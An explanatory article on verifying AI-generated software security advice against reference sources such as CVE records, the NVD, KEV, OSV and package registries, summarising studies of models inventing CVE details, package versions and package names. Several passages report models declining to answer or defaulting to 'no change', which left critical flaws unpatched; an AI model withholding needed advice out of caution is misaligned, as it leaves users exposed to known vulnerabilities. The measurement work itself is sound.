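# Checking AI-generated security advice against reference data before acting on it

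## What AI security advice claims and what it can be checked against

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to read, alter or shut down something they should not have access to. The US National Vulnerability Database, which lists flaws disclosed by researchers and software makers, gained more than 40,000 new entries in 2025 alone, according to *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Each organisation runs only a fraction of the affected software, but even there it cannot fix every flaw at once. It has to decide which flaws matter to it and what to do about them, and language models now write some of the advice used in those decisions.

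A recommendation is a machine-generated statement that someone should take a security action, such as installing a software version, changing a setting or disconnecting a machine from the network. It contains claims, each a single statement that a person or a program can check by comparing it with a reference source. A reference source is a record outside the model that people accept as authoritative for that kind of claim.

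### Where the advice comes from

Some AI security advice comes from an ordinary chat window. Singh and colleagues studied 45 analysts in one security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and responds to attacks. Over ten months the analysts put 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding or writing commands, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) notes that the analysts in this study kept the decisions for themselves. Developers also ask chat assistants about particular vulnerabilities by number. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues observed this on Reddit and Stack Overflow and copied it in their test prompts for *Using LLMs for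 Security Advisory Investigations* (2025). The reader decides how to act on a chat answer, and colleagues may never see the exchange.

Vulnerability scanners are a more systematic source. They compare the software on a machine with lists of known flaws and often produce thousands of findings. Vendors and researchers now use language models to turn these findings into instructions. The system that Arifin and colleagues built used fixed rules to cut one set of 3,983 findings to 82 high-priority items, and a model then drafted the repair advice. The system requires human approval for any action that is destructive or touches production systems. The agent in Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent* suggests an update or setting, which an administrator reads and applies by hand. The administrator can then press "Mark as applied", which adds a timestamp but doesn't change anything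 on any device.

In a SOC the advice concerns an attack that may be under way, so the proposed action is to isolate a computer, disable an account or block a network address. Microsoft's Security Copilot generates such responses for an incident, and Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* explains how customers can upload their own guidelines to improve them. Other products can also carry out the action. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* advertises a setting for each workflow that ranges from human approval to fully autonomous execution. Microsoft has offered automatic isolation, account disabling and address blocking in Defender since 2023, within limits set by policy.

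Practitioners are warier of language models than vendors are on their product pages. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, and a majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of those opinions concern older models. One security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a model on "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places implausibly close together in time.

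Finally, coding agents give advice by changing code. Most programs depend on other people's packages, and a file called a manifest lists these dependencies and their versions. An agent that edits the manifest has made a recommendation, even if nobody asked it about security. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes across 33,596 agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer reviews before merging.

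Some AI agents are meant specifically to fix security flaws. Users of GitHub, the code-hosting service, can assign an alert about a vulnerable package to an agent, which drafts a pull request and tries to fix any tests that the update breaks. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) also warns that such fixes "are not always correct". GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that fixes flaws in a project's own code and reruns the original scan before it opens the pull request. A clean rerun confirms that the alert has closed, but not that the program still works as intended.

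### Seven claims in one sentence

Take a recommendation that any of these systems might produce:

"Upgrade log4j-core to 2.15.0 on the billing server to fix CVE-2021-44228, which is critical and being exploited."

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write log files, and log4j-core is its main component. The one-sentence instruction contains at least seven claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

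| Subject of the claim | The claim in full | One way it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 is the number of a real, published vulnerability | The model invented the number |
| Product | That vulnerability is in log4j-core | It is in a component with a similar name |
| Affected version | The version now on the billing server is vulnerable | The server already runs a repaired version |
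| Fixed version | Release 2.15.0 exists and removes the flaw | The repair came in a different release |
| Severity | The vulnerability rates as critical | Its score falls in a lower band |
| Exploitation | Attackers are using it now | Researchers have shown an attack, but nobody has seen a real one |
| Presence | log4j-core is on the billing server | Only the test server has it |

The claim about the affected version is easy to miss because the sentence doesn't mention the version now on the server. The advice still depends on that claim, since there is nothing to fix if the server runs a safe version.

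Published advisories already come in separate pieces like these. Abdullah and colleagues reproduce one from GitHub's advisory database for Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software, with fields for the identifier, title, affected package, severity, weakness type, date and details. According to the details, the flaw affects Jenkins "before 2.3 and LTS before 1.651.2". LTS is the long-term support line, which receives fixes separately. Someone on LTS 1.651.2 is therefore not affected, although 1.651.2 is a lower number than 2.3. A fluent recommendation to "upgrade to 2.3" that omits the LTS version would send that person through an unnecessary major upgrade.

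### The records behind the claims

The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains and the US government sponsors. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are software makers that cover their own products. If the maker is not a CNA and will not request an identifier, or if the maker cannot be reached, the finder can ask MITRE for one directly.

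The CNA then publishes a CVE record, the public entry for the vulnerability, and must do so within 72 hours of disclosing the identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to identify at least one product and the type or cause of the flaw, though a CNA that cannot determine the cause may state that instead. A record "should" also give the fixed version, but this is not compulsory, so a valid record can omit the information that an upgrade recommendation depends on.

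From there the record passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs. This usually takes under an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. In a step called enrichment, NIST staff then add a weakness type, a severity score if the record has none, and a machine-readable list of affected products that scanners can match against an inventory. Since April 2026, they have routinely done this only for records that meet NIST's priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

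An identifier can also exist without a usable record. "Reserved" means that a CNA has set the number aside but has not yet published the details, and "rejected" means that the CNA has turned it down or withdrawn it.

Severity usually means a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst rates features of the flaw, such as whether an attack works over a network and how far it exposes data, and a public formula combines the ratings. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. Microsoft uses the same threshold to put "Expedite" at the front of a suggested Windows update, so an error that moves a score across 9.0 would change how quickly an administrator is told to act.

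CVSS describes how bad an attack could be, but not whether anyone is carrying one out. To check that, readers can use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that it has evidence of attackers using. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. Because EPSS is a forecast, a high score cannot establish the claim in the Log4j example that the flaw is "being exploited" now.

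OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), which Google launched in 2021, is a database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages. It collects advisories from GitHub and programming-language communities in a common format. Its entries use the same package names and version numbers that developers put in a manifest, so the two are easy to compare.

A vendor advisory is the software maker's own notice about a flaw. It often includes installation steps or a temporary workaround that the CVE record omits. A maker that is also a CNA must publish its vulnerability information on a public page that requires no login.

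Package registries support a narrower check because they show only which releases exist. Build tools download packages from these registries, such as npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java. *YUL* (2026) presents a guard for coding agents that relies only on this release information. When an agent writes an outdated version into a manifest, the guard blocks the edit and reports the latest release. This prevents the agent from using outdated or invented versions, but it doesn't detect flaws in the latest release.

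None of these public records covers the billing server. Checking the claim that log4j-core is present there requires environment data, meaning what the organisation knows about its own systems. One form of this data is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components inside a program, with their versions. An SBOM is useful for a library like Log4j because the library often comes inside another product and so would not appear in the list of installed programs.

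### Matching the record, trusting the record, suiting the environment

People who say they have "verified" a piece of security advice may mean any of three things.

Checking a claim may mean confirming that it matches the record. A recommendation that contains the number 2.15.0 matches if the vulnerability's record lists 2.15.0 as the fixed version. A short program can make this comparison without any judgement, and it will catch an invented identifier or a garbled version number.

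A CVE record may itself be wrong, and the CVE Program's rules allow for this. CNAs should correct material errors, they may reject a record after publication because no vulnerability existed, and anyone who disagrees with the content may dispute it. According to the CVE Program, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should still assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue. The NVD republishes CVE records, and the rules forbid a CNA's advisory to contradict the record that the same CNA wrote, so agreement between these sources may be one organisation's statement repeated.

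No public database can show whether the action suits this environment. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night do look like data theft, and the model's facts about the transfers were right, but it lacked the information that the company had scheduled them. Similarly, every claim about Log4j could be correct and upgrading tonight could still be a mistake, because the billing application fails with the new version or because the month-end invoices are running.

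Environment data can mislead too. The count of exposed devices in Microsoft's agent covers only desktop editions of Windows, not server editions. If the billing server runs a server edition, a count of zero is no evidence that the server is safe.

### The price of a wrong change and of a late one

Checking advice takes time, and the vulnerability stays open meanwhile, so an organisation has reason not to check everything until no doubt remains. The WannaCry ransomware, which Arifin and colleagues cite as a case of a badly handled vulnerability, spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Its victims had not installed the fix.

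Changes can also cause damage. For many alerts, the nearest patched version of a package installs without trouble, but GitHub warns that a major upgrade can remove or alter functions that the rest of the program calls. On a live billing server, that breakage would cause an outage. The repair can also take substantial work. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests coding agents on upgrades that require more than changing the version number, and gives the agent up to an hour to fix the code that the new version breaks.

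Two of the analysts whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about automated responses. One considered them too risky, while the other feared delay more than a model's mistakes. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," the second analyst argued, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. That argument depends on how easily someone can undo the action. It is sound for a locked account but much weaker for an upgrade that stops invoices from going out, or for isolating a machine on which other systems depend.

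Any checking process will sometimes pass a wrong recommendation (a false acceptance) and sometimes block or delay a correct one (a false rejection). Stricter checks usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. On the billing server, a false acceptance could take down invoicing, while a false rejection could leave a flaw unfixed for another night when attackers are already using it.

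## How often automated security advice is wrong

How much checking the billing server needs depends on how often a model's claims are false. The best evidence is on invented software versions and package names, which several teams have counted across tens of thousands of answers, including some from models released in March 2026. The evidence on vulnerability identifiers and on advice during an attack is weaker because it comes from smaller tests of older models.

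### Descriptions written from memory

Abdullah and colleagues tested what ChatGPT writes when given only a CVE identifier. They picked 100 real identifiers at random from GitHub's advisory database. They generated 100 more with a script and discarded any that appeared in the NVD. For each identifier, they asked ChatGPT for a title, the affected product and version, a severity level, a weakness type, a publication date and a description.

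One evaluator read the answers and marked an advisory "reliable" if somebody might believe it. By that standard, 96% of the advisories for real identifiers and 97% of those for invented ones were reliable. Most of the advisories marked reliable were still entirely false. The evaluator compared the 100 descriptions for real identifiers with the originals and judged 95 of them "totally different", three "quite different" and two "somewhat different". The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether each invented identifier was real or fake, and it identified none as fake.

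ChatGPT did far better in the opposite direction, returning the right identifier 94% of the time when given the text of a real advisory. This is probably because an advisory names a product and often a version, while the only information in an identifier's digits is roughly when someone reserved the number.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for invented identifiers. In 10% of cases it answered with the identifier of a real vulnerability, though the advisory described nothing real. A check that only confirms that the identifier exists would pass all of these, so it also has to compare the product and description with the record.

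Abdullah and colleagues ran these tests between April and June 2024, with no files attached and no connection to a vulnerability database. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well a current assistant performs, especially one that can search the web. They are better evidence against asking a model to recite a record from memory when anyone can look it up for free.

### Versions that do not exist

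The largest count of invented package versions comes from Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, part of its 2026 report on the software supply chain. Sonatype asked OpenAI's GPT-5, without access to a package registry, which version to upgrade to for each of 36,870 components from enterprise applications. In 10,235 cases (27.8%), the model named a version that does not exist. Sonatype sells a service that gives AI agents package version data, so it benefits if models without that data look unreliable.

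GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each answer. It invented 1.7% of the versions it recommended with high confidence, 19.2% of those with medium confidence and 47.4% of those with low confidence. But it gave a high confidence rating to only 1,359 recommendations, less than 4% of the total.

Sonatype repeated the test on seven models for *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, using roughly the same set of components. The oldest model dated from February 2025 and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Several of the earlier models invented about one version in four, while the best of the newer ones invented about one in 16.

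Some of this improvement may come from caution. The newer models advised "no change" for about 33% of components, compared with about 17% for the earlier models, and Sonatype counted that answer as inaction, not fabrication. The share of "no change" answers rose by about 16 percentage points while the share of invented versions fell by about 19, so caution could account for most of the fall, although the figures don't prove it. Keeping the current version was often reasonable, since 93% to 95% of the components that received this advice had no known vulnerability. In the rest, the most cautious models left between 800 and 900 critical and high-severity flaws in place.

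Academic researchers who do not sell such a product have found the same kind of error at a different rate. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to write Python code and put a version number beside every library the code imported. About 11% of the library uses had a version number that matched no published release.

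In 92% of the failures, the invented version number followed the library's numbering style but matched no real release. Several models wrote version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, an image-processing library whose real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. A reviewer who skims the code is unlikely to notice the missing digits, but a registry lookup will immediately show that the version doesn't exist.

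The 11% is not directly comparable with either Sonatype result, because it comes from coding questions rather than requests for security advice, and the models chose a version from scratch instead of upgrading an existing one. Still, all three results suggest that version numbers from an unaided model need to be looked up every time.

### Packages that do not exist

A model can also name a package that doesn't exist. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, while open-source models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. These models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. None did better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had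 the lowest rate in the earlier test at 3.59%, but the one open-weight model among the five did about as well as the commercial ones.

An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented version because an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it. Developers who follow the model's advice then install that code. This attack, called slopsquatting, targets names that models tend to invent. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one upload.

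Such registrations are uncommon so far. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had gained a real package within six months. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. While the malware was online, those packages would have passed a check that they existed.

Checks against reference data can also be wrong. In earlier versions of his paper, Churilov compared package names with lists saved in 2025 and reported 127 names that all five models had invented. In November 2026 he replaced the lists with queries to the live registries, and every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. Some packages had appeared after the lists were made. In 26 cases the model's code had been right, because a Python library can have different names for import and installation. The pillow image library, for example, is installed as "pillow"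 but imported as "PIL". An organisation that checks packages against an old copy of a registry, or confuses the two kinds of name, will wrongly reject valid packages in the same way.

### Versions that exist but make things worse

A registry lookup can't detect when a recommended version exists but is a bad choice. In the GPT-5 test, Sonatype found that the recommended upgrades would have made 345 components less secure, slightly under 1% of the total. The recommendations included color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, two JavaScript packages that attackers had hijacked to steal cryptocurrency. The hijacking happened after the model's training data ended.

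Wang and colleagues report much higher numbers. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the programming tasks involved at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Two design choices raise these figures. The researchers chose only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and where a model named no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaws in that.

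The most common vulnerable version in the study was Django 6.0.1, with 400 cases spread across all ten models. But GPT-5.4 never named a release later than August 2025, when its training data ends, and Django 6.0.1 is newer than that. The researchers must therefore have substituted this version in at least some of the 400 cases.

For each model, between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities in the versions it chose were already public before its training data ended, so most of the exposure did not come from newly disclosed vulnerabilities. The models tended to pick old, popular releases, probably because these appear in more tutorials and code. The typical version was released between 9 and 31 months before the model's training data ended. Instructions in the prompt to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number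 of vulnerable choices.

### With a lookup tool

Sonatype also connected GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, to its own recommendation service for access to version data. On 397 difficult components, 6.8% of the versions the model gave did not exist. Without any tool, the figure on the same components was 88.9% for GPT-5 Nano and 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two Nano results differ partly because of how the company chose the sample. It included about 220 of the components because GPT-5 Nano had already invented versions for them. The comparison with Opus is fairer, although it compares a model that has a tool with one that doesn't, and the company sells the tool.

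The remaining 6.8% may be the most useful number for someone designing a checking process. It amounts to 27 invented versions from a model that could have looked up every one. Calling the tool was optional, and the model could also ignore or garble the results. Access to the right data reduces errors, but someone still has to check the final answer against that data.

### Advice during an attack

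Incident response is harder to score because several different actions may be reasonable. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used a staged attack on a Windows network, with a team of human defenders responding live. The researchers' system searched the logs for signs of the attack and passed the results to a model, which described what the attacker had done and recommended defences. The researchers compared these recommendations with the defenders' actions in three consecutive windows of five or six minutes.

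Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had a reported average precision of 76% and average recall of 89%. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that matched something the defenders did, and recall is the share of the defenders' actions that the model recommended.

| Window | Defenders' actions | Model's recommendations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:30–15:35 | Revoke certificate, reset KRBTGT, restart domain controller | The same three, plus disable user and reset password | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
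| 15:35–15:40 | Reset KRBTGT, restart domain controller, reset password, disable user | Disable user, reset KRBTGT, restart domain controller | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 15:40–15:46 | Restart domain controller, reset password, disable user, reset KRBTGT | Revoke certificate, disable user, restart domain controller | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The domain controller is the server that manages logins for the whole network. KRBTGT is a built-in account whose key protects the network's login tickets, so resetting that key can invalidate tickets an attacker has forged.

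In total, the model made 11 recommendations, of which eight matched, and it covered eight of nine defender actions, a pooled recall of 89%. One more miss would have cut recall to 78%. Cadet and colleagues counted nine defender actions rather than 11 because they treated a password reset as unnecessary once the model had advised disabling the account. That is sensible, since nobody can log in to a disabled account, but a strict count would give a recall of eight of 11, or 73%.

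The averages also give much the same weight to different kinds of mismatch. Two of the three unmatched recommendations, to disable the user and reset the password, came in the first window. The defenders did both in the next window, so the advice may have been early rather than wrong. The model recommended the KRBTGT reset in the first two windows but omitted it in the last, and that omission could leave an attacker with working tickets.

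Cadet and colleagues also asked eight models 129 factual questions about 17 recorded malware incidents, such as which computer was infected and which outside servers were controlling it. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the expected answers and GPT-5.2 found 68%. In one incident, GPT-5.2 listed addresses belonging to Microsoft and its Azure cloud service as possible attacker servers. An automated system that blocked those addresses could have cut the company off from services it was using.

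These results may overstate the system's performance. The researchers developed their log searches on the same types of attack that they then tested, and the malware exercises come from public websites that also publish the solutions, so the models may have seen some of them in training. For one incident, the researchers also gave the models raw logs without first searching for the relevant parts, and Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 100% to 50%. Only 158 of the 3,694 log entries fit into its input, and the evidence of the attacker's servers was in later entries.

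### Repairs

There is also little evidence on whether the repairs work. For *SoK*, a review that has not yet passed peer review, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected more than 50,000 sources on how well AI systems find, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities. They conclude that fixing, which includes checking someone else's fix, is the least measured of these tasks. Across the field, reported results range from expert-level correctness to large numbers of invalid reports that software maintainers have to reject.

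The review covers writing patches but does not rate deploying them, because deployment has no comparable test of correctness. Advice for the billing server is mostly about deploying patches. A patch-writing score would not reflect the damage if a sound patch stopped the invoices.

Security fixes written by people also fail sometimes. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability, so an organisation that demands perfect advice from a model is setting a higher standard than software makers meet.

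### How small error rates combine

Most of these studies score one kind of claim at a time, but a recommendation is only fully correct if all its claims are. The Log4j recommendation contains seven. Suppose the inventory has already confirmed that log4j-core is on the billing server, which leaves six, and suppose the model is right 97% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.97 multiplied by itself six times:

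0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

About one recommendation in six would therefore contain at least one false claim. Arifin and colleagues' system produced 82 high-priority items from one set of scanner findings. At this rate, about 14 of them would contain an error. For 97% of recommendations to be entirely correct, the model would need to be right on about 99.5% of individual claims.

Real errors are not fully independent. A model that confuses one vulnerability with another will probably get the product, the affected version and the severity wrong together. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer recommendations. The share of fully correct recommendations would be 97% if all six claims always failed together, and 82% if no two ever failed in the same recommendation. Assuming independence gives a figure near the low end of that range, so it is a cautious assumption for planning.

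Claims also differ in reliability, and one weak claim can cause most of the errors. Suppose five of a recommendation's claims are each right 99% of the time, but the fixed version it names exists only 72% of the time, as in the GPT-5 test. Even if every version that exists is the right one, only 69% of recommendations are fully correct. If a registry lookup removes the recommendations with invented versions, 95% of the rest are fully correct. Improving any one of the other five claims from 99% to 100% would add less than one percentage point.

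### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the GPT-5 test, there were about 30 invented versions for every upgrade that reduced security. Most invented versions do little direct damage, because the package manager can't find them and installs nothing. The flaw stays open and a developer loses some time, but the failure is visible. A real version with a worse flaw installs normally, and the team may close the ticket believing it has fixed the problem.

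If a better model halved the number of invented versions but prevented no harmful upgrades, the share of recommendations with neither error would rise by about 14 percentage points. Eliminating all 345 harmful upgrades would raise that share by less than one point. An organisation that chose between the two improvements by accuracy alone would choose to reduce invented versions.

A rough cost estimate can reverse that choice. Suppose a failed installation wastes ten minutes and an unsafe upgrade takes 40 hours to clean up. These times are only illustrative, but with the error rates from the GPT-5 test they give:

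- invented versions: 27.8% × 10 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes per recommendation
- less secure versions: 0.94% × 2,400 minutes ≈ 22.5 minutes per recommendation

The rarer error costs about eight times as much as the more common one. The gap could be wider on a billing server, where an outage costs more than the hours staff spend repairing it.

Measured accuracy also depends on how a study treats answers that contain no advice. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages as a share of the packages it mentioned, but the lowest as a share of all its answers, at 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those answers couldn't contain an invented package. Similarly, a "no change" recommendation can't add to a count of invented versions. But on a server with a critical flaw, it could be the most harmful answer available, and no installation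 error would alert anyone to it.

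## Choosing a reference source for each claim

No single database is enough to verify all seven claims in the Log4j recommendation, so a checker needs a source for each type of claim and a fallback for when that source doesn't cover the claim.

The best source for a claim is usually one with first-hand knowledge. A software maker can tell which release contains a fix because its own staff wrote the fix. NVD analysts, by contrast, work from the references in the CVE record and other public information, according to NIST's *CVE FAQs*, so an NVD entry is largely a machine-readable summary of other people's statements.

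The delays below are rough working figures, except where a rule or a published count supports them.

| Claim | Source that settles it | Usual delay | Known gaps | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The identifier exists and is valid | CVE List | Up to 72 hours after disclosure of the number, but assigning a number can take months | Reserved numbers have no public details | Vendor advisory |
| Affected and fixed versions: commercial software | Vendor advisory | Often none, because the notice comes with the fix | Old versions that the vendor no longer supports | CVE record, then the NVD's product list |
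| Affected and fixed versions: Linux package | The distribution's security tracker | Hours to weeks | Software that came from elsewhere | The package's change log |
| Affected and fixed versions: open-source library | OSV or GitHub advisory | Days | Entries that nobody has matched to a package | The project's release notes |
| Severity | The CNA's score in the CVE record | Usually none | About one new record in ten has no CNA score | NVD score, or a CVSS rating by the organisation's own staff |
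| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | KEV | Days to more than a year | Flaws without an identifier or a remedy | Other catalogues, vendor advisory |
| Exploitation is likely | EPSS | Daily update | The organisation's own exposure | Treat the likelihood as unknown |
| A version exists | Package registry | Minutes | Whether the version is safe | The project's release page |
| A setting is correct | Vendor documentation for the installed version | Usually none | Unusual combinations of products | Published baseline, then a test system |
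| The software is on the host | The organisation's own inventory | Time since the last scan | Bundled libraries, unmanaged machines | Query the host directly |

Affected and fixed versions take up three rows because the answer depends on who built the copy on the server. In July 2024 the OpenSSH project, which makes a widely used remote-login program, fixed a serious flaw (CVE-2024-6387) in release 9.8. Debian, a Linux distribution, kept its stable users on 9.2 and backported the fix, meaning it applied the fix to that older version and changed only the end of the package's version number, to "deb12u3". A checker that compares 9.2 with 9.8 will report a repaired server as vulnerable, whereas Debian's own tracker correctly lists it as fixed.

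Advice about settings is harder to check than the other claims. Baselines, such as the CIS Benchmarks from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are published lists of recommended settings for a product. They can show that experts generally recommend a setting, but not that an application such as billing software will still work after the change. Baselines also lag behind new releases, so the vendor's documentation for the installed version should come first.

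### What NIST changed in April 2026

Many organisations used to answer most of these questions from the NVD, because NIST aimed to enrich every CVE record. NIST gave up that aim on 15 April 2026.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had been falling behind for two years. Contractors enrich its records. The US Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor but had no replacement ready. That left the NVD short of staff until late November 2024, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. CISA also didn't renew its funding for the work in 2024. The backlog grew from 13,000 records in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

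NIST reports that submissions of new records grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up.

NIST now gives priority to three categories, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists:

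- vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, including operating systems, web browsers, login systems, network protection and backup tools

NIST aims to enrich KEV entries within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). Every other record still appears in the NVD, but NIST has no plans to enrich it soon. NIST first labelled these records "Not Scheduled" and two days later described them as "Lowest Priority". It also moved its whole backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". The backlog contained no KEV entries because NIST had always dealt with those first. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, but NIST promises to do so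 only "as resources allow".

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records that already have one from the CNA. When a CNA changes a record after enrichment, NIST now repeats its analysis only if it knows that the change materially affects the data. An NVD product list can therefore be older than the current CVE record.

Log4j would still qualify under these rules because CVE-2021-44228 is in the KEV catalogue. A flaw in the invoicing application on the same server might not qualify unless a federal agency also uses that application. NIST has not released an exact list of products, so outsiders can't reliably predict which records will qualify, as the blogger Jericho points out in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (2026).

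### What the NVD has covered since

Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 valid CVE records published between 15 April and 15 June 2026. NIST had analysed 6,759 of them (about half) and left 5,099 (38%) unscheduled, while 1,583 were still waiting. Only 2,645, about one in five, had a severity score from NIST. Bos's company sells enrichment data, so it benefits when the NVD looks incomplete.

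NIST's median time to analyse a record fell from nearly six days in April to under two days in June. The median includes only finished analyses, so it understates the delay, especially for recent months, when many records are still waiting.

CNAs provide a score for about 89% of new records, so the shortage of NIST scores is less serious than it looks. However, they provide standard product identifiers, known as CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) names, for only about 16%. Both figures come from a public scorecard by the researcher Jerry Gamblin, cited in Minimus' *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management*.

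If the 16% also applies to the 5,099 unscheduled records, about 4,300 of them, nearly a third of all records published in the two months, have no CPE identifier from either the CNA or NIST. A scanner that relies on CPE alone would miss these vulnerabilities, even on affected machines.

The NVD's statistics have been hard to follow. Jericho recorded 123,755 "Not Scheduled" records on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 had gone. A likely explanation is in NIST's announcement, where NIST said it planned to move records it had deferred in 2025 into a category called "Modified After Enrichment", in batches over two weeks. Three of the drops Jericho recorded were between 18,000 and 20,000 records each, which looks like batches, and he left "Modified After Enrichment" out of his comparison. If this is right, the missing records still have their old data, which NIST's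 analysts may not have revisited since the records changed.

In May 2026, the Department of Commerce OIG concluded in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) that NIST had not managed the database well enough to clear the backlog or keep pace with new submissions. NIST then asked the public how to modernise the database, posing 30 questions about automation and AI with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). Anyone building a checker should plan for the NVD as it is now.

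### The CVE program and the European database

The federal contract for the program that runs the CVE List nearly lapsed in 2025 before CISA extended it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that, in June 2026, lawmakers were planning an amendment to write CISA's role in the program into law.

The list is growing quickly. CNAs had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by 18 September, and one forecast puts the year's total at 96,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). That month CISA published a plan to improve the records' quality. The plan includes possible metrics, such as how often records need correcting after publication, but no targets or deadlines.

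Tom Alrich leads a working group on software identifiers at OWASP, a software security non-profit. He told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that nothing in CISA's plan would address the CVE program's most important problem, the large and growing share of new records with no machine-readable software identifier. Gamblin's figures show the same gap.

Identifiers can also arrive late. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a CNA, told IT Pro (*CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026) that some vulnerabilities get one "almost immediately" while others wait "weeks or even months", depending on who assigns it. During that wait, a vendor advisory may be the only public record of a flaw.

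The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has run the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) since May 2025. It combines vendor notices, international identifiers and other public information, according to Playtech's *Europa își construiește propria bază de vulnerabilități*. This makes it a useful backup if an American service goes offline. It is less useful as a second opinion, because an EUVD entry may repeat the vendor notice that an NVD analyst read.

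ENISA has also gained authority within the CVE program. In August 2026 it supervised 20 CNAs, eight of which had moved from MITRE. In December it joined CISA and MITRE as the third organisation at the program's top level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. The program now depends less on one government, but this doesn't make any individual record more accurate.

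### What a missing entry means

A check has three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and not found. A missing entry contradicts a claim only if the source should contain every valid answer.

The live npm registry should list every public release of a JavaScript package, so if a model recommends a public version that isn't there, the registry contradicts the claim. The NVD's product lists are far from complete, so if a product is missing from them, the verdict is "not found". An inventory can establish that log4j-core is absent from the billing server only if the last scan covered that server and looked inside other programs for bundled libraries.

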